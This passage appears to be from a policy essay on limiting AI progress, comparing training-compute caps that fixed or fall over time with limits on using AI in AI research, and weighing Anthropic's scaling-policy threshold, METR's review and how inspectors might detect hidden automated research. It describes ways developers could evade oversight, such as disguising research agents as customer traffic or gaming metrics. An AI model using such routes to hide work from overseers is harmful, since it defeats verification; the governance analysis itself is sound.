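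Miotti would let one international laboratory train above the cap and share the benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar plan by Bilge that reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory. Such a laboratory might recover a good part of the benefits lost under the cap. But it would also have the strongest automated researchers in the world, so the objection would apply to it too, and the outcome would depend on who ran it.

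Fewer governments would sign up to a lower cap, and this could lose more time than the lower cap gains. European law treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Neither bans models of that size. A government that has only just agreed to regulate at 10²⁵ is unlikely to accept a ban at a tenth of that.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both periods are much shorter than the 80 months in the table for a speed-up of 2. The countries left out would start from the current frontier with no cap, so a cap of 10²⁷ signed by every country with advanced chips might well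 hold for longer than a cap of 10²⁴ signed by two countries.

A lower cap would also mean inspecting far more developers and data centres. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs about a million dollars, so a 10²⁸ run would cost about ten billion if cost scales in proportion. Only a few companies and states can spend ten billion dollars on one model, but a university department or a medium-sized firm could afford a million. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power 100 H100s. A thousand H100s can exceed the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days.

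However, a run can break the limit and still be far too small to produce a superintelligence. In the example, an illegal run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 500,000 times too small. A treaty could reasonably put most of its inspectors at the large sites and leave small breaches to national police, at least until efficiency has risen several hundredfold.

### A cap that falls

Governments could start with a high cap and lower it as algorithms improve. In the example, a cap that starts at 10²⁸ would keep developers a hundredfold short of superintelligence for as long as its scheduled reductions kept pace with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

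| Months at the old pace | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10²⁸ | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ | Level of the falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| 27 | 10²⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 53 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 106 | 10³² | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 160 | 10³⁴ | 10³⁰ | 10²² |

The fixed caps fail after 53 and 160 months, when effective compute reaches 10³⁰. The falling cap never fails in theory, but by month 160 it has dropped to 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips can do in a week. Inspectors would then have to monitor almost everyone who owned a few AI chips. So a falling cap also works for only a limited time, unless algorithms stop improving.

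The main advantage of a cap that starts high and falls each year is that governments could sign it without banning any current model. The stricter limits would come later, when the danger was easier to see. The main weakness is that companies could keep using models trained before the cap fell. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP while the cap falls 2.8-fold a year from 10²⁸, the two meet after about ten months at 4 × 10²⁷. Companies would then own models trained with four times the compute of today's largest, and could still use them for research as the cap kept falling. Starting the cap at 10²⁴ would prevent companies from training those larger models.

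None of the proposals has an automatic schedule. Miotti's draft has yearly reviews, and Scher and colleagues propose a technical body whose changes either power can veto. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit when tests show that smaller models have caught up. Each of these requires somebody to decide to lower the cap. A schedule would be safer, because the cap would keep falling unless somebody decided to stop it, and rivals meeting about AI are most likely to deadlock.

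Choosing the rate is difficult. If the schedule were based on 2.8-fold progress a year and algorithms actually improved tenfold, effective compute at the ceiling would rise 44-fold in three years and use up most of the hundredfold margin. If the schedule fell too fast, countries would lose useful models unnecessarily and be tempted to leave. Regular tests could correct the rate, but tests on small models can miss improvements that help only at large scale.

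Sudden advances are harder for any schedule to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A hundredfold margin could absorb two such jumps (7.2² is about 52) but not three. A cap that starts at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ and falls would have more room for surprises and ban many fewer models than one at 10²⁴. That is probably the better choice for governments that doubt they can act quickly but can't agree to the MIRI limits, provided they also address the research that existing models can already do.

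## Limiting the use of AI in AI research

Unlike a lower cap, which restricts the next model, a process limit can restrict what companies do with the models they already have. In the running example, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP lasts 27 months if AI doubles the pace of progress. If companies had to stop using AI for AI research, the pace would fall back towards its earlier level and the cap would last nearly 53 months. It is difficult to define where AI research by AI begins and to catch companies that go past that point.

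### Who draws the line, and where

The agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its Article VIII also forbids dangerous AI research, meaning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Work on a better training algorithm would be banned for the first reason. Work on training one large model across many small clusters would be banned for the second, because it would help developers hide their training runs. The ban applies to anyone who does such research, so a mathematician could violate it with pencil and paper.

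*A Narrow Path*, a plan from Miotti's group ControlAI, would instead ban building or using AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. People could still improve algorithms at human speed, so the ban would remove the feedback loop but keep much of the progress. The phrase "at machine speed" presumably exempts ordinary programming software, but people would dispute what it covers. For example, an engineer who accepts forty suggestions from an AI assistant in an hour is working faster than a person could alone, but slower than a machine.

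Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from fully automating AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their paper, argues that such an "intelligence recursion" could give one country a lead that nobody else could close. Rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage it, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. However, a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside how much of a laboratory's research still involves people. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, and still couldn't determine how much AI was speeding up research there. A spy agency would have less information on which to base a decision to attack.

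Companies have also written triggers into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its highest level at the point where AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A government could not safely use that trigger for a cap. If "several" means three, a developer at the ceiling would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the trigger. The other 38 months' worth would take less than eight months.

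| Design | What sets it off | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Research that advances superintelligence or hides it | Treaty inspectors | Prohibition |
| ControlAI | AI that improves AI at machine speed | Regulators | Prohibition |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Fully autonomous AI research | Rival states | Sabotage |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Five times the 2024 pace | OpenAI | A halt until it has adequate safeguards |
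| Anthropic | Twice the old pace | Anthropic | More security, monitoring and reporting |

Anthropic's trigger is the most instructive, because a developer has had to apply it to its own models while the evidence was coming in.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires three things. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improving at twice the old rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or compute alone would not count. The trend, if it continues, must also seem likely to bring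 even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate of progress, two such years happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold.

In this example, if training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3. They are then improving three times as fast, although overall progress has only doubled. Algorithms would keep improving under a cap on training runs. At three times the old pace, a developer would close the hundredfold gap in 18 months, rather than the 27 months that a speed-up factor of 2 suggests.

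Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in its study of Anthropic and has not seen the unredacted version. If compute for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, then labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the figure today is about ten, as if each researcher at Anthropic were doing ten days of work every day.

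Anthropic's staff said something similar in October, when they estimated their own gain at about 12 times on average in informal polls on the company's chat system. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But Kwa, starting from the amount of code in July, estimated a gain of only about 2.5 times. Either AI now helps with much more than coding, or it contributed less to the doubling than Cotra assumes. Cotra's argument also weakens the apparent match between Kwa's figure and METR's. Kwa's factor of 1.7 was for research alone, and if compute supplies half of the growth, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

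Anthropic was right to define the threshold by the pace of progress. If the threshold were AI doubling each researcher's output, AI would, on any of these estimates, have crossed it some time ago. But pace has to be measured against a baseline, and Anthropic uses both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. If a capability index rose 10 points in an ordinary year and 14 points a year in the best stretch, progress would have to reach 28 points a year rather than 20 to cross the threshold. The first baseline also gets harder to estimate every year, because nobody at a leading company will see research done without AI again.

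### Three months from "less than 2" to a crossing

Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July and put the acceleration below 2. The company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR, which had read the private version of the report, thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. However, Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

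The published estimates then rose quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's safety documents for two newer models put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and then about 1.7, before METR estimated 1.9. Zinner compared successive drafts of Anthropic's share prospectus and found that the company changed its account within two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR reported |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic: the speed-up is below 2 |
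| 26 October | Anthropic: it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic: this has already happened to it once, and it may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic: its new model, Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic: the company has met the threshold |

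The last two entries do not contradict each other. The first is about a single model, while Anthropic explained that the second is "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic's determination rests on the expectation that progress will double, whereas Cotra had concluded four days earlier that it already had.

Acting on expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores come in after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a measurement. Zinner found that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would score, but Anthropic redacted them.

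At twice the old pace, the 118 days from 15 July to 10 November would bring almost eight months' worth of progress, or one full doubling of algorithmic efficiency in the running example. If the July models had crossed the line, the developer would have covered a seventh of the distance to superintelligence before declaring that they had, even though an outside evaluator was on site for most of that time.

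### When the developer holds the trigger

Anthropic could have acted in good faith throughout, because the threshold fell in a range where honest people with the same data disagreed. But the company made every judgement call. Its definition excludes extra headcount, so somebody there had to decide how much of the speed-up came from new colleagues and how much from Claude. The staff had no consensus on this, and Brinsa recounts that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest reason.

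METR had already found problems with an easier judgement when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. The company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk from those models was very low. The survey error was small, but one answer matters in a small survey, and nobody outside the company would have known about it if METR had not seen the data.

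The company also had a great deal of money at stake. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop in which AI builds AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic was therefore judging whether its own business plan had become dangerous. It did declare the crossing, which counts in its favour. But it did so in a share prospectus, where investors can sue over a misleading omission, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Securities law may have prompted the declaration as much as the safety policy did.

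Anthropic's policy does little to slow the research down. The company plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI will search for threats. It also plans to publish its progress, subject to outside review. I would call only one clause a brake. It commits Anthropic to delay development, but only when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That evidence is unlikely to exist while several companies are closely matched.

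 Its other promises to hold back depend on rivals taking the same precautions.

The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite moved the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The threshold for AI research has also changed since March 2025, when Anthropic had separate levels for automating entry-level work and for a dramatic acceleration. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

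Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rewrite a threshold or get around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. That may be reasonable, but it means the written threshold doesn't reliably predict what companies will do, and a treaty partner would have only that threshold to rely on.

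Even external review depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic guarantees a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold. Under this rule, a company that wrongly judged its model to be below the threshold would not have to get a review. Anthropic invited METR to do a review even though no rule required it.

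Anthropic's defence is that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to whoever has the weakest protections. This is a fair reason not to expect companies to restrain themselves, but it doesn't count against a trigger controlled by someone else. Anthropic agrees, and its policy recommends that third parties oversee all leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

### The calls of 2026

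Anthropic had already raised the idea of a slowdown in June, in its essay on AI that builds itself. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its view that slowing the technology, if anyone could do so effectively, would "likely be a good thing". The think tank agreed with the warning but thought Anthropic had understated how hard control would be. On 12 September Amodei went further and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will on its own accept evaluators inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

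Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the most direct request for a process limit. He asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, and Brakel later endorsed the request. Türk can't bind governments or companies, and his request doesn't specify how much AI research by AI would be too much.

A week later, on 21 September, a group of leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". They did not define those thresholds or mention self-improvement.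 Testing before release would also come too late to limit the use of AI in AI research, because companies use their models internally before releasing them.

Twenty-two officials from 20 countries and the European Commission signed. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why Aguirre counted 22 countries.) The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. The United States and China, where companies train nearly all the leading models, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, India or Japan. The statement remained open to others. The signatories did not ask for a process limit, and they could not have enforced one on any of the companies discussed here.

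Brakel said the proposals for an international institution were excellent first steps, as was the suggestion by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to use on-site inspectors. He warned governments not to give the companies protection from liability in exchange. That risk is real, because a company that had passed an inspection could use the result to defend itself in court.

### Where help with code becomes self-improvement

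An incident in Anthropic's June essay shows how hard it would be to write the rule. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days.

Any software company would want such help, as would a hospital with a crashing server. But the jobs were training runs, so by repairing them Claude sped up AI development. A ban on AI that improves AI would either cover this repair, along with most modern programming at an AI company, or exempt it, along with much of the work that produces the speed-up. In April, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer service for developers a thousandfold. Those fixes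 improved a product rather than a model, but the same agent could do both kinds of work in one afternoon.

Safety research makes it harder to limit the use of AI in AI research. AI agents have studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one, which matters for keeping AI under control. But a method for doing this might also make models more capable, by allowing them to be trained on tasks where people can no longer check the answers. If a rule exempted safety research, someone would have to decide whether such work qualified, and companies would have a strong incentive to say it did.

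Supporters of process limits can reply that laws often draw lines on a continuous scale. A speed limit works although nothing changes at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. A process limit need not cover every bug fix if it covers the most important step, removing people from the loop. Anthropic has moved towards such a rule. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes possible, and is considering a policy change to preserve human control.

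How much this would slow research depends on what people have to approve. A developer with a million H100s could run about 300 large trials a year at 10²⁶ FLOP each, fewer than one a day. If the rule covered only those trials, one employee could approve them all while agents did everything else at full speed. If it covered every small trial and code change, it would slow research a great deal, but people would soon be approving hundreds of changes they had not read. Requiring people to understand the research would be better than requiring them to sign off on it, but compliance would be much harder to check.

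### What a hidden research programme looks like

Research also leaves fewer traces than a giant training run. If OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate, a thousand automated researchers would need only one part in 20,000 of the chips' capacity. That share would not be noticeable in a power bill or a satellite image, and from outside it would look like the usage of a moderately busy customer. A year's work might produce only a few pages of instructions for a better training run.

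A ban on AI research seems easier to enforce when people do the research. There are few top researchers, and they publish and change jobs. Inspectors can interview them, and some would report a secret project. Automated researchers do not publish, talk to inspectors or report secret projects unless somebody sets them up to do so. A government that banned work on new algorithms and enforced the ban by monitoring scientists could miss a laboratory where five people supervised ten thousand AI agents.

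An automated researcher's instructions, code and results all pass through a server, where the company can store them. A treaty could require an agent to write down every thought, which it could not require of a scientist. The logs that Anthropic plans to keep on its AI development would therefore be useful to an inspector. They would also be useful to Anthropic, which warned investors that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own research as Claude takes over more of the work. But reading the logs could leak algorithms, a problem Carlsmith describes, and an inspector who could read only summaries would depend on whoever wrote them.

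Logs help only with laboratories that inspectors know about and that keep honest records. A company could also obey the limit for two years and then break it, using the chips, models and staff it already had. It could restart its agents in an afternoon, whereas a company that wanted to break a limit on compute would first have to find more chips.

The harm from slow detection depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI doubles the pace, a developer that cheats undetected for six months makes 12 months' worth of progress, only six more than if it had obeyed. If AI makes research ten times faster, the developer makes 60 months' worth, which is more than the whole hundredfold gap. Slow inspections would therefore be tolerable at today's pace but useless at the pace that critics of the cap fear, so governments that want a process limit have a reason to set it up early.

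### What inspectors could measure

If a process limit cannot be based on a clear line, it could be based on metrics. Companies already collect several useful ones, and some are public.

| Measure | Public figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic in May | Can't go much higher |
| Success on open-ended tasks | 76% at Anthropic in May, up 50 points in six months | Claude judges the success |
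| Score on standing in for researchers | 62.8% for Anthropic's best internal model in its August report | The company writes the test |
| Share of compute that runs automated researchers | None | Same chips and models serve customers |
| Date when most staff get a new model | Known to METR | A small team can have it earlier |
| Pace of a capability index | 1.9 times the old pace at Anthropic | Comes late, with a wide range |

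The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect, because companies record every change to their code. But the share can't exceed 100%, and research could go from twice the old pace to ten times while the share rose only from 80% to 99%. How often people have to correct an agent or take over from it would be more informative. Anthropic reports that this rate has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks.

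Inspectors who track the pace of a capability index could miss the model that would worry them most. In August Anthropic described an internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead of earlier models on the company's capability index, about a month of progress. On the test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't bother to give it general skills because it was for internal work. If so, a company could build a strong AI researcher that barely raised the index used to measure the company's speed-up.

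The share of compute that goes to automated researchers would be harder to disguise. It is also a good indicator of intent, since a company that moves a tenth of its chips to running research agents has decided they are worth the compute. The date when most staff get access to a new model is valuable too, and Brinsa calls it one of the most useful in METR's assessment.

No single measure would be enough, and companies would learn to game any measure that had consequences. A regulator would need several, with a baseline fixed in advance and the legal power to see companies' private figures. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. That could work once for one American company, but a treaty would also need Chinese companies to disclose the same kind of information on a regular schedule.

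### Why a compute ceiling is easier to check

To check compliance with a compute ceiling, an inspector has to know how many chips a developer has and how long they ran. She doesn't need a baseline from before AI helped with the research, or to judge whether Claude or a new colleague was responsible for an improvement, and she can do most of the job without understanding the algorithms.

Her mistakes would also matter less. If she miscounts the chips by 10%, she misjudges the effective compute by 10%, which is about one month of algorithmic progress at the old pace (8 × log₂ 1.1 ≈ 1.1). By contrast, reasonable analyses of Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9, which in the example puts the end of the cap anywhere from 48 months away to 18. A ceiling will probably rest on a wrong estimate of how much compute superintelligence takes, but inspectors can at least tell whether a developer has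 obeyed it.

Governments could gain this advantage by setting the process limit as a number of chips. A developer might have to run all its automated researchers in one separate facility with, say, 10,000 H100s, while its other chips trained permitted models and served customers. Inspectors would count the chips in the facility and check the traffic going in and out. Checking the traffic is the difficult part, because a company could disguise research agents as customers in its main data centres. The hardware verification technology that Brakel wants governments to fund could help with this.

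The limit on chips would have to fall over time. If better algorithms halved the compute an automated researcher needs every eight months, 10,000 chips would run eight times as many researchers after two years, and keeping their number constant would mean cutting the facility to 1,250 chips. A ceiling on training compute has the same problem, but a limit on chips is easier to set. A regulator can measure how many researchers a chip can run today by running them, and doesn't have to guess how much compute superintelligence would take.
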